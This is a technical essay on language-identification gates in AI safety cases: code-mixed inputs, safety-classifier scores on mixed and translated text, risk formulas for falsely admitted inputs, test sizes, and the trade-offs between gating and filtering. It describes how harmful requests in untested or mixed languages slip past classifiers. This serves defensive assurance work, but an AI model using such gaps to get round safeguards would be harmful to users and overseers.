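A rule that checks each segment depends on where the gate divides the text. LLM Guard's sentence mode would separate the Spanish instruction from the English before it. F5's 128-token chunks would not, because the whole message fits into one. Neither would separate the languages in "Write her un poema corto sobre el mar", which switches language mid-sentence. Such changes are common. The Spanish-English messages that Radoła and colleagues used averaged 57 characters and almost three switches.

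Checking each word avoids this problem but produces more false alarms. If a program labels 92.8 percent of words correctly and its errors are independent, it gets every word right in only 22 percent of 20-word messages. Errors probably cluster, and they are likely to be rarer in plain English. Still, a gate that stops a message over a single out-of-scope word would stop many messages it should admit.

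The operator must also decide what to do with a message when only part of it passes the gate. Deleting the part that fails can change the message's meaning. If a user writes "Write her a poem, pero no menciones su edad" ("but don't mention her age"), a gate that removes the Spanish also removes the condition. Translating the Spanish into English gives the model text in a tested language and, if the translation is right, keeps the condition. Asking the user to rephrase is slower but doesn't rely on a translation.

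### Safety evidence for mixtures

Suppose the developer also tests the system in Spanish and adds Spanish to the declared scope. All three rules would then admit the birthday message, even though the developer still hasn't tested messages that mix the two languages.

A filter that works well in each of two languages may still fail on messages that mix them. For example, a filter meant to block requests for chocolate cake recipes by searching for "chocolate cake" and "pastel de chocolate" could pass every test in English and every test in Spanish, yet miss "un cake de chocolate". Modern safety classifiers don't work from lists of phrases, so testing is needed to find out whether they have a similar weakness.

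*PolyGuard* (Kumar, Jain and colleagues, 2025) measured how well 11 safety classifiers recognized harmful content in English, in translation and in text that mixed languages. The table shows F1 scores for five of the classifiers on one set of prompts.

| Classifier | English | Translated | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| PolyGuard (Qwen version) | 87.9 | 83.0 | 85.1 |
| Aegis-Defensive | 83.9 | 75.2 | 80.4 |
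| MD Judge | 83.0 | 42.5 | 74.1 |
| OpenAI moderation | 73.3 | 63.8 | 68.1 |
| Google moderation | 74.5 | 73.6 | 72.9 |

For 10 of the 11 classifiers, the score on mixed text fell between the scores on English and translated text, so the lower of those two would have been a safe estimate. Google's score fell outside that range by less than a point. On a second set of prompts, which had no translated version for comparison, mixing languages lowered scores more. MD Judge's fell from 91.2 in English to 50.0, and OpenAI's from 82.8 to 74.2.

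*BanglaShield* (Kabir, Tariquzzaman et al., 2026) compares the same prompts in Bangla and in Bangla mixed with English, Hindi or Urdu. Three safety classifiers missed slightly more of the 1,351 unsafe prompts when the languages were mixed. PolyGuard's miss rate, for example, rose from 32.7 to 35.2 percent. Among six general language models used as classifiers, the change in miss rate ranged from a 3.4-point drop for Llama 4 Maverick to an 8.7-point rise for Command A+. A program mixed the languages by replacing about 40 percent of the words, so the mixed prompts don't follow the grammar of natural code-switching. The researchers didn't test the prompts in English, so the results can't show whether classifiers miss more unsafe prompts in a mixture than in either language alone.

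A model may also perform about as poorly on a mixture as on the weaker of the two languages. In *Does the Truthfulness Signal Survive Code-Mixing?* (2026), Llama 3.1 gave factually accurate answers 86.4 percent of the time in English, 24.2 percent in Hindi and 24.4 percent in a mixture of the two. The paper tested accuracy rather than a safeguard, but its results suggest that averaging the results for two languages may be a poor way to predict the result for a mixture.

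Developers can improve a safeguard by training it on mixed text. Kabir and colleagues trained their own classifier on Bangla in both scripts and on mixed text. It missed 0.7 percent of the unsafe prompts in Bangla script and 1.0 percent of the mixed ones. The test prompts came from the same sources as the training prompts, and the same program mixed both sets, so the classifier would probably miss a larger share of unsafe messages in real use.

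A declared scope should therefore list tested mixtures separately, so that the gate can compare the whole set of detected languages with the list. If the list contains "English" and "Spanish" but not "English with Spanish", the gate stops the birthday message until the developer has tested that combination. Seven languages form 21 pairs, so a developer would probably start with the pairs that users mix most often.

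## From error rates to the risk a safety case must carry

A gate's errors let in some untested inputs and keep out some tested ones. The claim in a safety case, however, is about harm, for example that at most one input in 10,000 leads to a harmful answer. The developer has evidence for that figure only within the declared scope. Once the gate lets other inputs through, the figure for the whole system depends on how many there are and how much more often they lead to harm than inputs within the scope.

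### The risk per admitted input

The calculation needs five numbers:

- *q*, the share of all inputs that are outside the declared scope
- *a*, the false admission rate, or the share of those inputs that the gate admits
- *r*, the false rejection rate, or the share of in-scope inputs that the gate rejects
- *h*, the share of in-scope inputs that lead to harm if admitted
- *H*, the same share for out-of-scope inputs

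The gate admits a share *qa* of all inputs from outside the scope and a share (1 − *q*)(1 − *r*) from inside it. The out-of-scope share of the admitted inputs is therefore

w = qa / (qa + (1 − q)(1 − r))

and the risk per admitted input is

(1 − w)h + wH

The evidence supports only *h*. Dividing the risk by *h* shows how far the true figure exceeds it:

1 + w(H/h − 1)

In this invented example, a system receives 1,000,000 inputs, of which 3 percent are out of scope. The gate wrongly admits 20 percent of the out-of-scope inputs and wrongly rejects 2 percent of the in-scope ones. Harm occurs in 1 in 10,000 in-scope inputs and 1 in 100 out-of-scope inputs.

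| | Inputs | Rejected | Admitted | Harmful outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **In scope** | 970,000 | 19,400 | 950,600 | 95 |
| **Out of scope** | 30,000 | 24,000 | 6,000 | 60 |
| **Total** | 1,000,000 | 43,400 | 956,600 | 155 |

About 0.63 percent of the admitted inputs are out of scope, but they cause 39 percent of the harm. The overall risk is 1.62 in 10,000, about 1.6 times the figure the evidence supports.

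The gate is still useful, because without it there would be 397 harmful outcomes instead of 155. But a figure of 1 in 10,000 in the safety case would be wrong, even though the developer's tests were accurate and the gate stopped four out of five untested inputs.

The gate also rejects 43,400 inputs, and 19,400 of them, or 45 percent, were in scope. An operator who took the rejections as a count of out-of-scope traffic would put it at 4.3 percent instead of 3. If both error rates are known, the true share can be recovered from the share of inputs rejected:

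q = (share rejected − r) / (1 − a − r)

This gives (0.0434 − 0.02) / 0.78, or 3 percent. The result is sensitive to *r* because most traffic is in scope. An operator who believed the false rejection rate was 3 percent instead of 2 would get 1.7 percent and underestimate the risk.

### What drives the result

The table changes one number at a time and keeps the others as in the example.

| Change | Out-of-scope share of admitted inputs | Risk, as a multiple of the supported figure |
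|---|---|---|
| None | 0.63% | 1.62 |
| 1% of traffic out of scope | 0.21% | 1.20 |
| 10% of traffic out of scope | 2.2% | 3.2 |
| 5% false admission | 0.16% | 1.16 |
| 50% false admission | 1.6% | 2.5 |
| No false rejection | 0.61% | 1.61 |
| 10% false rejection | 0.68% | 1.68 |
| Harm in 1 in 1,000 out-of-scope inputs | 0.63% | 1.06 |
| Harm in 1 in 10 out-of-scope inputs | 0.63% | 7.3 |

When few admitted inputs are out of scope, the excess risk is roughly the out-of-scope share of traffic times the false admission rate times the ratio of the two harm rates. Halving any of these factors roughly halves the excess. In the example, the excess is 0.03 × 0.2 × 100 = 0.6.

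The operator controls the false admission rate but not the share of out-of-scope traffic, which can change even if the system stays the same, for instance when a product becomes popular in a new country. If that share rose from 3 to 10 percent, the risk would double without any change in the gate's measured error rates.

False rejections hardly affect the risk per admitted input but matter a great deal to users. Suppose a stricter threshold cut false admissions from 20 to 5 percent and raised false rejections from 2 to 10 percent. The gate would prevent 45 more harmful outcomes from untested languages and reject 77,600 more messages in tested ones, or about 1,700 for each additional harmful outcome prevented. Whether the stricter threshold is worthwhile depends on how serious the harm is.

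Making the system safer in the tested languages doesn't solve the problem either. If the developer reduced in-scope harm tenfold, to 1 in 100,000, the total would fall from 155 harmful outcomes to about 70, because the 60 from outside the scope would remain. The true risk would then be 7.3 times the supported figure. A stronger safety claim for the tested languages therefore requires a better gate.

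A developer can also work backwards from the excess risk allowed in the safety case. In the example, keeping the risk within 10 percent of the supported figure would mean that the gate could admit at most 3.2 percent of the out-of-scope inputs.

### The harm rate outside the scope

*H* is the hardest number to obtain because it describes languages the developer hasn't tested. Published comparisons give some idea of the ratio between the two harm rates, but their results differ.

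In *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation*, Gaikwad (2026) gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, 75 harmful requests in English and in machine translations into Hindi, Swahili, Bengali, Yoruba and Tagalog. The model gave no unsafe answers in English, but it answered 35 of the 375 translated requests unsafely (9.3 percent). Most of these requests included some background text. The unsafe rate was 19 percent for requests with background text and 4 percent for plain requests.

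The difference between English and the other languages is unlikely to be due to chance, but we can't tell from this test how many times riskier the other languages are. English had no unsafe answers in 75, so its true rate could be almost 4 percent, which would make the other languages two to three times as risky, or near zero, which would make them hundreds of times as risky. A small safety classifier judged the answers, and no Yoruba speaker checked the Yoruba ones.

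*Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* cites a 2024 finding that low-resource languages were about three times as likely as high-resource ones to elicit harmful content, even when users weren't trying to elicit it. A ratio of 3 in the invented example would put the risk only about 1 percent above the supported figure. The ratio can also be below 1. In *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (2026), 22 configurations of language models were more vulnerable in English than in low-resource languages. For such a model, falsely admitting inputs in those languages could lower the average risk, but the developer would have to test the languages to know.

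Results on harmful requests also don't directly give the rate of harm per input, since most users never send a harmful request. The ratio between results inside and outside the scope applies to ordinary traffic only if both groups of users send harmful requests equally often. People seeking harmful output can choose which language they write in, so average traffic is not the worst case.

### Good test scores and rare languages

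The same arithmetic explains why identifiers with excellent test scores can produce very poor collections of text. The cause is the base rate, which is how common each language is in the text they label.

In *Language ID in the Wild*, Caswell, Breiner and colleagues (2020) set out to collect web text in a thousand languages. Their largest identifier covered 1,629 languages and had a median F1 score of 97.9 percent on text held out from training. They ran a 224-language version, with a median F1 score of 96.8 percent, on about 100 billion web documents. As a precaution, they labeled every sentence separately and kept only those whose label matched the most common one in the document.

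People who spoke each language or a closely related one then checked samples of the results. The median precision was 5.5 percent, so for a typical language, about 19 in 20 sentences were in another language or in none. Precision was 49 percent for Twi, 5 percent for Oromo, 2 percent for Swiss German and zero for Guinea-Bissau Creole.

For a language that makes up a share *x* of the web,

precision = x × recall / (x × recall + (1 − x) × false positive rate)

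Caswell and colleagues give the example of a language with 10,000 pages among 100 billion. An identifier with 99 percent recall finds 9,900 of them. If its false positive rate is 0.01 percent, it also mislabels 10 million other pages as that language, so its precision is about 0.1 percent. On a test set with equal amounts of each language, the same identifier would look nearly perfect.

Some errors had causes other than base rates. About half of the sentences labeled Oromo were English sentences containing the word "essay" at least three times, because "essa" is among the most common four-letter sequences in Oromo. Clean test sentences would rarely reveal this problem. Labels for a rare language can still be reliable. Divehi, the language of the Maldives, has its own script, and 98.8 percent of the sentences labeled Divehi were in Divehi. Cherokee also has its own script, but only 16 percent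 of the sentences labeled Cherokee were correct, partly because people use Cherokee characters that look like Latin letters to decorate text in other languages.

Newer identifiers haven't removed the problem. Penedo and colleagues used GlotLID to collect documents in three languages, then asked native speakers to check 2,000 for each. Before additional filtering, precision was 69 percent for Bavarian but about 2 percent for Moroccan Arabic and for Gilaki, a language of northern Iran.

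### A gate for a common language

These results might suggest that a gate for English would be full of text in other languages. In fact, the mixture is reversed. Someone collecting Oromo looks for a rare language among a great deal of English, whereas an English-only gate mostly receives the language it is supposed to admit. Suppose a service gets 1,000,000 messages in English and 100 in Oromo, and the identifier labels them as follows:

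| | Labeled English | Labeled Oromo |
|---|---|---|
| **English messages** | 999,000 | 1,000 |
| **Oromo messages** | 90 | 10 |

Only 1 percent of the messages labeled Oromo are in Oromo, so the label is useless for collecting Oromo text. The same 1,000 errors give the English-only gate a false rejection rate of 0.1 percent, which most operators would accept. The English label has a precision of 99.99 percent, but the gate still admits 90 percent of the Oromo messages.

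Precision is therefore a poor measure of a gate for a common language. It equals 1 − *w*, the in-scope share of admitted inputs, so it stays high when nearly all traffic is in scope, however many out-of-scope inputs the gate admits. In the earlier example with 3 percent out-of-scope traffic, the gate's precision is 99.4 percent. If the gate admitted every out-of-scope input, its precision would still be 96.9 percent.

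Penedo and colleagues note that false positives matter less for languages that are common on the web. That is true for building a dataset, but the errors at a gate may fall almost entirely on one group of users.

Overall accuracy also hides them. Dent and colleagues point out that a program can get a language completely wrong and lose almost no overall accuracy if that language makes up less than a thousandth of the text. In the Oromo example, the identifier correctly labels 99.9 percent of all messages.

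### Why averages hide single languages

Published false positive rates are usually averages over many labels, and these are small almost by construction. Each mislabeled text is a false positive for exactly one label. If a program mislabels a share *e* of all texts and has *L* labels, none of which covers a large part of the test, the false positive rates of all the labels add up to about *e*. Their average is therefore about

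e / L

Meister and colleagues report an average false positive rate of 0.002 percent for their identifier on GlotLID's test set. The test set has 1,940 labels, so this rate corresponds to a wrong label on about 4 percent of the texts. In tests by Ortiz Suarez and colleagues, GlotLID's average rate was 0.1 percent on 76 languages and 0.006 percent on 1,351. Multiplied by the number of languages, both rates come to roughly 8 percent, so the lower rate does not show that GlotLID was more accurate on the larger set, where its F1 score was lower.

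An operator can avoid this problem by using only the false positive rate for the English label, but that rate is itself an average over all the other languages. Suppose a test contains 1,000 texts in each of 200 languages besides English, and the identifier labels 900 of the Nigerian Pidgin texts as English and makes no other errors of this kind. The false positive rate for English is 900 / 200,000, or 0.45 percent, but an English-only gate admits 90 percent of the Pidgin texts. Adding another 800 languages that the identifier never confuses with English would lower the rate to 0.09 percent, and the gate would still admit the same share of Pidgin.

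The same caution applies to real tests. Van der Goot's 2,034-language identifier wrongly labeled roughly 180 texts as English, an average false admission rate of 0.01 percent. That average doesn't show how the errors were spread across languages. They could in principle all have come from one language, and with 1,000 texts per language, the false admission rate for its speakers would then be about 18 percent.

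Nigerian Pidgin is a realistic candidate for such an error. Informal Pidgin is fairly easy to recognize, as in Caswell and colleagues' example "abeg, you fit help me?" ("please, can you help me?"). But formal Pidgin can be identical to English, as in "Structured, goal-oriented education". Caswell and colleagues recommend reporting false positive rates with respect to major languages such as English, but add that only a rate for one specific pair, such as the share of English sentences labeled Pidgin, is fully independent of the mix of languages in the test. A gate for English needs the reverse rate, the share of Pidgin sentences labeled English.

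The false admission rate *a* in the risk formula is also an average over languages. The 20 percent in the invented example could mean that the gate admits 20 percent of the messages in every excluded language. If 5,000 of the 30,000 out-of-scope messages are in Pidgin, it could also mean that the gate admits 4,500 of those (90 percent) and 1,500 of the other 25,000 (6 percent).

The difference affects the risk whenever some languages are more dangerous than others. Writing *qⱼ*, *aⱼ* and *Hⱼ* for the share of traffic, false admission rate and harm rate of each excluded language *j*, the harm from outside the scope, per input received, is

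Σ qⱼ aⱼ Hⱼ, with the sum running over the excluded languages

Suppose the system causes harm on 1 in 10,000 inputs in both English and Pidgin, but on 1 in 100 inputs in the other excluded languages. The 6,000 admitted messages then cause about 15 harmful outcomes, and the overall risk is about 1.2 times the supported figure. If the rates for Pidgin and the other excluded languages are swapped, the admitted messages cause about 45 harmful outcomes, and the overall risk is about 1.5 times that figure.

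The first case is safer than the second because the gate stops most of the messages in the dangerous languages. Averaging the harm rates over all 30,000 out-of-scope messages hides this. The average is 0.84 percent in the first case and 0.18 percent in the second, which makes the first look almost five times as dangerous. The *H* in the simple formula therefore has to be the harm rate among the out-of-scope inputs that the gate admits.

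### How many tests are enough

To find the false admission rate for one excluded language, a developer can run messages in that language through the gate and count how many it admits. If it admits none, the true rate may still be above zero. When the true rate is *p* and the tests are independent, the probability of seeing no errors in *n* tests is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5 percent gives the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with a perfect result:

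p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

Carter and Woolson derive this limit in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies* (2004) for small medical trials where no patient has a particular side effect. They warn against concluding from such a trial that a treatment is harmless. The table applies the formula to a gate.

| Tests without an error | Rate that the result supports, at 95% confidence |
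|---|---|
| 10 | Below 26% |
| 30 | Below 10% |
| 100 | Below about 3% |
| 299 | Below 1% |
| 2,995 | Below 0.1% |

At least 299 error-free tests are needed to support a claim that the false admission rate is below 1 percent, while 100 error-free tests support only a limit of about 3 percent. If one error occurs, the 1 percent claim requires 473 tests.

A good gate can easily fail such a test. If the true rate is 0.5 percent, half the limit, the gate has only a 22 percent chance of getting through 299 messages without an error. A developer who expects occasional errors should plan a larger test and decide in advance how many errors to allow. Adding tests until the result looks acceptable would undermine the 95 percent confidence.

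The numbers apply to each language separately. Spreading 300 tests evenly over 50 excluded languages gives six per language. An error-free result is good evidence about the average over those languages, but six error-free tests in one language are compatible with a false admission rate of 39 percent. Testing all 50 properly would take 14,950 messages. Even then, if the true rate were exactly 1 percent in every language, two or three of the 50 would probably pass by luck.

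Existing test sets are often too small for this. The Universal Declaration of Human Rights provides about 90 lines per language, so a perfect result would support an error rate below about 3.3 percent. In CommonLID, 68 of the 109 languages have at least 299 lines. Kikuyu has 62, so a perfect result would support a rate below 4.7 percent. Nigerian Pidgin, one of the languages an English-only gate is most likely to admit, has only two lines, so an identifier that labeled both correctly could still mislabel three quarters of all Pidgin messages.

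The formula also assumes that the test messages resemble the real ones and are independent of one another. Three hundred lines from one website, or 300 messages from one user, are much weaker evidence than 300 messages from different people.

The most representative sample would come from the service's own traffic, but finding enough messages in rare languages would take a lot of reading. If 3 percent of messages are out of scope, people would have to read about 10,000 randomly chosen messages to find 299 that are out of scope. If 0.5 percent are in Pidgin, they would have to read about 60,000 to find 299 in Pidgin. Using an identifier to find these messages would be quicker but would bring back the selection bias in CommonLID.

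Measuring harm rates takes even larger tests because the rates are usually much lower. Supporting a rate of 1 in 10,000, the in-scope figure in the invented example, would take about 30,000 representative inputs with no harmful outcomes. A developer is unlikely to test every excluded language this way. For most of them, *H* will remain an assumption, and the safety case will depend more on keeping the false admission rate low.

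## How a safety case can rely on an imperfect identifier

The safety case for a language gate should distinguish the error rates the developer has measured from those it has assumed. One common way to do this is to write the case as a set of claims, each supported by evidence and an argument, in the format that Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) describe in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*.

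### The claims and what would defeat them

The main claim for a system with a gate is that the risk per admitted input stays below a stated limit. It depends on four others:

| Claim | Evidence it needs | What would defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| **Tested languages:** the system is safe enough in the declared languages | Safety tests in every language, script and mixture on the list | Test prompts that differ from real messages, such as only standard English |
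| **Gate:** the gate keeps out all but a stated share of other inputs | False admission rates for each excluded language, at the operator's threshold | A language that users write in but the developer didn't test |
| **Remainder:** the inputs that still get in are few enough or harmless enough | An estimate of out-of-scope traffic, and harm tests in the languages the gate most often admits | Growth in that traffic, or a high harm rate in one of those languages |
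| **Upkeep:** the other three claims stay true after launch | Monitoring, and a deadline for fixing problems | An unnoticed change to the identifier, the model or a filter |

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) claims that a hypothetical AI assistant's safeguards will stay in place and remain effective throughout the deployment. It also claims that the test requests represent what users ask for. This second claim would not hold if the tests were only in English and many users wrote in Hausa. The assistant's safeguards include classifiers that block harmful requests, but no language check.

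*Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022), a closer precedent from the car industry, presents a full safety case for the pedestrian detector in a simulated emergency-braking system for rural roads. The system includes a check for images unlike those in its training data. A 2026 review, *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production*, cites the paper as an example of connecting a runtime check to the safety argument instead of relying only on tests before launch.

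The declared scope also has a precedent in self-driving cars, whose developers define an operational design domain, the conditions in which the car should work properly. Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, proposed defining one for general AI models too, because they have too many possible uses for their risks to be evaluated without it. *Grading the Graders* (2026) adds that developers must define the domain in advance, as a test on inputs that a program can check. Defining it afterwards as whatever the system handled well would be circular.

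"Written in English" doesn't strictly meet this requirement, because no program can check it without error, but "GlotLID gives English a score above 0.9" does. If that were the declared scope, there would be no false admissions by definition, but a creole message that GlotLID scores above 0.9 for English would be in scope. The safety tests would therefore have to include such messages as often as users send them.

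The redefinition doesn't remove the problem, but it suggests a useful extra test. A developer can measure harm on a random sample of admitted messages, which will include the gate's mistakes at roughly the rate they occur among all admitted messages. The sample has to be large if harm is rare, and the result applies only while the traffic stays similar.

### Uncertainty wrappers

The uncertainty wrapper, which Kläs and Sembach introduced in 2019, is a program that surrounds a model and estimates how likely each of the model's results is to be wrong. *Towards Identifying and Managing Sources of Uncertainty in AI* (Kläs, 2018) separates three sources of error: the model's own limitations, poor input quality, and use outside the conditions for which developers trained and validated the model. Scope compliance means staying within those conditions.

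The wrapper estimates the effects of input quality and scope separately. *A Study on Mitigating Hard Boundaries of Decision-Tree-based Uncertainty Estimates* (Gerber, Jöckel and Kläs, 2022) describes both estimates for cars. A decision tree sorts images by factors such as rain and distance into groups with similar error rates. Fresh data then give an upper limit on each group's error rate, at a chosen level of confidence. A second model estimates the probability that the car is outside the intended scope, for example from its GPS position. According to *Timeseries-aware Uncertainty Wrappers for Uncertainty Quantification of Information-Fusion-Enhanced AI Models* (Groß, Kläs and colleagues, 2023), this second model can use fixed boundaries or measure how similar the input is to the development data.

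For a language gate, message length would be a quality factor, since a five-word English message is in scope but hard to identify. Language would be a scope factor, since a long Swahili message is out of scope even though it is easy to identify.

Kläs, Jöckel and colleagues (2022), in *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases*, turn the separation into a formula. If *p* is the failure rate inside the scope and *q* the probability that an input is outside it, the overall failure rate is at most

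p(1 − q) + q

The second term assumes that every out-of-scope input causes a failure. The researchers make this assumption because there are infinitely many such inputs and no test can represent them all. If a check catches a share *d* of them, the limit falls to

p(1 − q) + q(1 − d)

Their example is a component that recognizes stop signs in Germany and may miss at most 0.2 percent of them. If 0.05 percent of uses are out of scope, tests must show a miss rate of about 0.15 percent or less. Suppose half of the out-of-scope uses occur because the car has left Germany, and a GPS check catches 99 percent of these. Then *d*, the share of out-of-scope uses detected, is 0.495, and the miss rate in tests can be as high as about 0.175 percent.

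### When a fallible classifier judges the scope

The formula has the same structure as the risk calculation for a language gate, with 1 − *d* as the false admission rate. But Kläs and colleagues doubt that developers can estimate *d* for detectors that learn what in-scope data look like. Developers have no representative sample of out-of-scope inputs, so they can measure false alarms but not the share of out-of-scope inputs that the detector catches. The researchers count the GPS check in the calculation but consider it questionable to count the learned detectors, which they recommend as a last line of defense.

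A language identifier falls between the two. A developer can collect Swahili text and measure how much of it the gate stops, but can't do this for languages without test text. The formula can treat the two groups differently:

p(1 − q) + Σ qⱼaⱼ + q₀

The sum runs over the excluded languages in the gate's tests. For each language *j*, *qⱼ* is its share of traffic and *aⱼ* is its false admission rate. The term *q₀* is the share of traffic from all other out-of-scope inputs, and the developer has to assume that the gate admits all of them.

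Suppose 30,000 of 1,000,000 messages are out of scope. Of these, 29,000 are in languages for which tests support a false admission rate of at most 1 percent, and 1,000 are in untested languages. The developer must allow for 290 admissions from the first group and, without test results to support a lower figure, all 1,000 from the second. The untested languages make up one thirtieth of the out-of-scope traffic but more than three quarters of the assumed admissions, so testing the gate on more languages could strengthen the safety case considerably.

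Most messages a chatbot receives in Swahili are ordinary questions, so it is much too pessimistic to assume that every out-of-scope input the gate admits causes harm. In the previous section's example, where 1 in 100 out-of-scope inputs led to harm, the gate could admit up to 3.2 percent of them and keep the risk within 10 percent of the supported figure. If all of them led to harm, the limit would be 0.032 percent, and showing that the gate met it would take about 9,500 error-free tests. A practical safety case therefore needs some evidence of how often out-of-scope inputs cause harm.

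The pessimistic assumption has the advantage of holding even if the gate and the other safeguards fail on the same messages. A language identifier and a content filter read the same text, so an unusual spelling could cause errors in both. A developer who assumes a lower harm rate should measure it on messages that got past the gate.

The formula also needs an estimate of *q*. Kläs and colleagues say statistics alone usually can't provide one, and they suggest adding deliberately pessimistic expert estimates. The gate's own labels are a poor source because they don't show its false admissions.

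Finally, the formula counts every detected out-of-scope input as safe. That is reasonable if the car can slow down or hand control to the driver, but refusing a message can cause harm. *Safety That Does Not Transfer* (Gabriel, Olawuyi and colleagues, 2026) tested medical advice in English and Hausa and counted a failure to give urgent advice in an emergency as harmful. By that standard, a health service's gate could cause harm by rejecting a Hausa message about a child too ill to drink.

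### Enforcing the scope

Developers can respond to these difficulties in three ways. One is to enforce the declared scope with an identifier that can abstain, and to refuse or reroute any input whose language it can't identify. The argument for this is that safety evidence covers only the tested conditions. *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (2026) applies this strictly to AI agents, holding that operating outside the certified domain invalidates every guarantee that depends on that domain.

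Gabriel and colleagues wrote 12 questions about malaria, sickle cell disease and tuberculosis in English and Hausa. Two Hausa speakers scored the answers against Nigerian guidelines, from 2 for correct to −1 for harmful. Five small models that can run on local computers averaged 1.57 in English and −0.03 in Hausa. They gave harmful answers to 5 percent of the English questions and 25 to 38 percent of the Hausa ones, depending on how the researchers counted unintelligible answers. The study is small, but a developer using one of these models would have good reason to block Hausa inputs.

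The model itself is unlikely to enforce the scope reliably. *OffTopicEval* (2025) found that language models often fail to refuse requests outside an assigned subject when those requests resemble permitted ones. The test covered subjects rather than languages, but the result is still a reason to use a separate gate.

The gate's threshold also needs justification. *SCOPE* (2026), a study of when language models should abstain from judging answers, notes that a simple confidence threshold has no calibration guarantee. Conformal prediction can set a threshold that has one. *Sample-Efficient Safety Assurances using Conformal Prediction* (2021) uses it to tune warning systems to a chosen miss rate, such as 5 percent, with very little data.

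A developer could run 99 out-of-scope messages through the identifier, record their in-scope scores, and set the gate to admit only messages that score above the fifth highest of those scores. A new out-of-scope message from the same mix is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking, so it has a 5 percent chance of being in the top five and getting in.

This 5 percent is an average over languages and over possible samples of 99 messages, so the gate could still admit nearly every message in Nigerian Pidgin.

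The main drawback of enforcing the scope is that it denies service to speakers of untested languages and to people whose English the identifier doesn't recognize. Enforcement is easiest to justify when out-of-scope inputs could cause severe harm, tests show that the identifier rarely admits out-of-scope text in the languages users write, and rejected users have an alternative.

### Protecting every input

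An operator can apply every safeguard to every message, whatever its language label, and use the label only to add caution, for instance by sending a message to a stricter filter or turning off the model's ability to make purchases. A wrong label then does much less damage, because it can never turn a safeguard off.

A safety case can rely on an imperfect identifier if the safeguards handle languages that the developer hasn't fully tested. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) offers some evidence that they can. Granite Guardian, a small safety classifier, flagged all of the Farsi fraud prompts and 96.5 percent of the Farsi prompts seeking sensitive information. An operator would also need its false alarm rate on harmless Farsi messages, because a classifier that flagged every Farsi message would score 100 percent on both sets of prompts.

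This approach requires extra computing, exposes everyone to false alarms, and may create false confidence. A filter that works poorly in Hausa adds little protection even if it checks every Hausa message. Systems that use tools also need protection at more than one point. *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety* (2026) recommends separate safeguards at each stage and adversarial testing in more languages. High catch rates and low false alarm rates across many languages, including ones absent from the filter's training data, would favor this approach over a gate.

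### Extending coverage

The remaining approach is to drop the gate and extend safety tests and safeguards to more languages. This addresses the lack of evidence directly, and it becomes more attractive as models improve. MultiJail, an earlier test of harmful prompts in ten languages, found more unsafe answers in low-resource languages. When *ROK-FORTRESS* (2026) repeated the test on 13 models from 2025 and 2026, the gap had largely closed for leading models and was only 0.04 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The one leading model in the medical study also scored 1.75 in Hausa, not far below its 2.00 in English.

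*The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) reports that models' internal representations of harmful prompts in low-resource languages were only weakly connected to the representations associated with safety in English. This held whether the researchers translated the prompts literally or adapted them to the local culture. The evidence is correlational, but it is a reason not to rely on translated tests alone.

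Claims of wide coverage also need checking language by language. *Language-Specific Gaps in AI Safety Training Datasets* (2026) examined 20 datasets for Hausa, Swahili and French, and found that general claims of multilingual coverage often didn't hold for individual languages.

A low rate of harmful answers may not last. *AfriGuard* (2026), a safety test for African languages, doesn't count an answer as safe if it avoids harm only because it is incoherent or in the wrong language. A model that responds to a harmful Yoruba request with nonsense may respond with usable instructions after an upgrade. If a gate's remainder claim is that admitted inputs are harmless enough, an upgrade may make that claim false too.

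Extending coverage requires native speakers, new tests after every major change, and a decision about where to stop, since no developer will test 7,000 languages. It makes the most sense when a few languages account for most of the out-of-scope traffic.

The table compares the approaches using the previous section's example of 1,000,000 messages, of which 30,000 are out of scope. The additional assumptions are also invented.

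| Approach | Assumption | Harmful outcomes | Messages refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| **No change** | No gate or extra safeguard | 397 | 0 |
| **Enforcing the scope** | The gate admits 20% of out-of-scope messages and rejects 2% of in-scope ones | 155 | 43,400 |
| **Protecting every input** | An extra filter stops 80% of harm in tested languages, 60% in others, and 1% of harmless messages | 139 | About 10,300 |
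| **Extending coverage** | 25,000 of the out-of-scope messages are in languages that the developer makes as safe as the tested ones | 150 | 0 |

Under these assumptions, the three approaches prevent similar amounts of harm, but the gate refuses far more messages. Their ranking is sensitive to these assumptions. If the filter caught only 30 percent of harm in untested languages, 229 harmful outcomes would remain, more than with the gate. If the out-of-scope traffic were spread over hundreds of languages, covering a few more languages would achieve little.

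An operator can also combine them. The gate and the filter together would leave about 43 harmful outcomes if the filter works equally well on messages the identifier misclassified. Extending coverage to the most common excluded languages would then reduce the number of people the gate turns away.

### What to watch after launch

Lee and colleagues link the claims in a safety case to live measurements, building on the dynamic safety case systems that Cârlan and colleagues proposed in 2024. For a gate, the most important measurements come from people reading samples of admitted and rejected messages. These readers need to know only the declared languages, because they just have to decide whether each message is in scope.

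In the example, the gate admits 956,600 messages and rejects 43,400. Suppose readers check a random 5,000 of the admitted messages and 1,000 of the rejected ones. They should find about 31 out-of-scope messages in the first sample and 553 in the second. Scaled up to all the messages, these counts imply that the gate admits about 6,000 out-of-scope messages and rejects 24,000, a false admission rate of 20 percent. Estimating this rate requires both samples. Because the estimate depends on only 31 out-of-scope messages in the admitted sample, the true rate could plausibly be from 14 to 25 percent.

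The abstention rate is easier to track, since the gate can log it automatically. A sudden rise may mean that users have started writing in a new language or style. A steady rate is weaker evidence that nothing has changed, because an identifier that confidently labels Pidgin as English won't abstain more often when Pidgin traffic grows. Users' countries and declared languages can reveal such growth without relying on the identifier.

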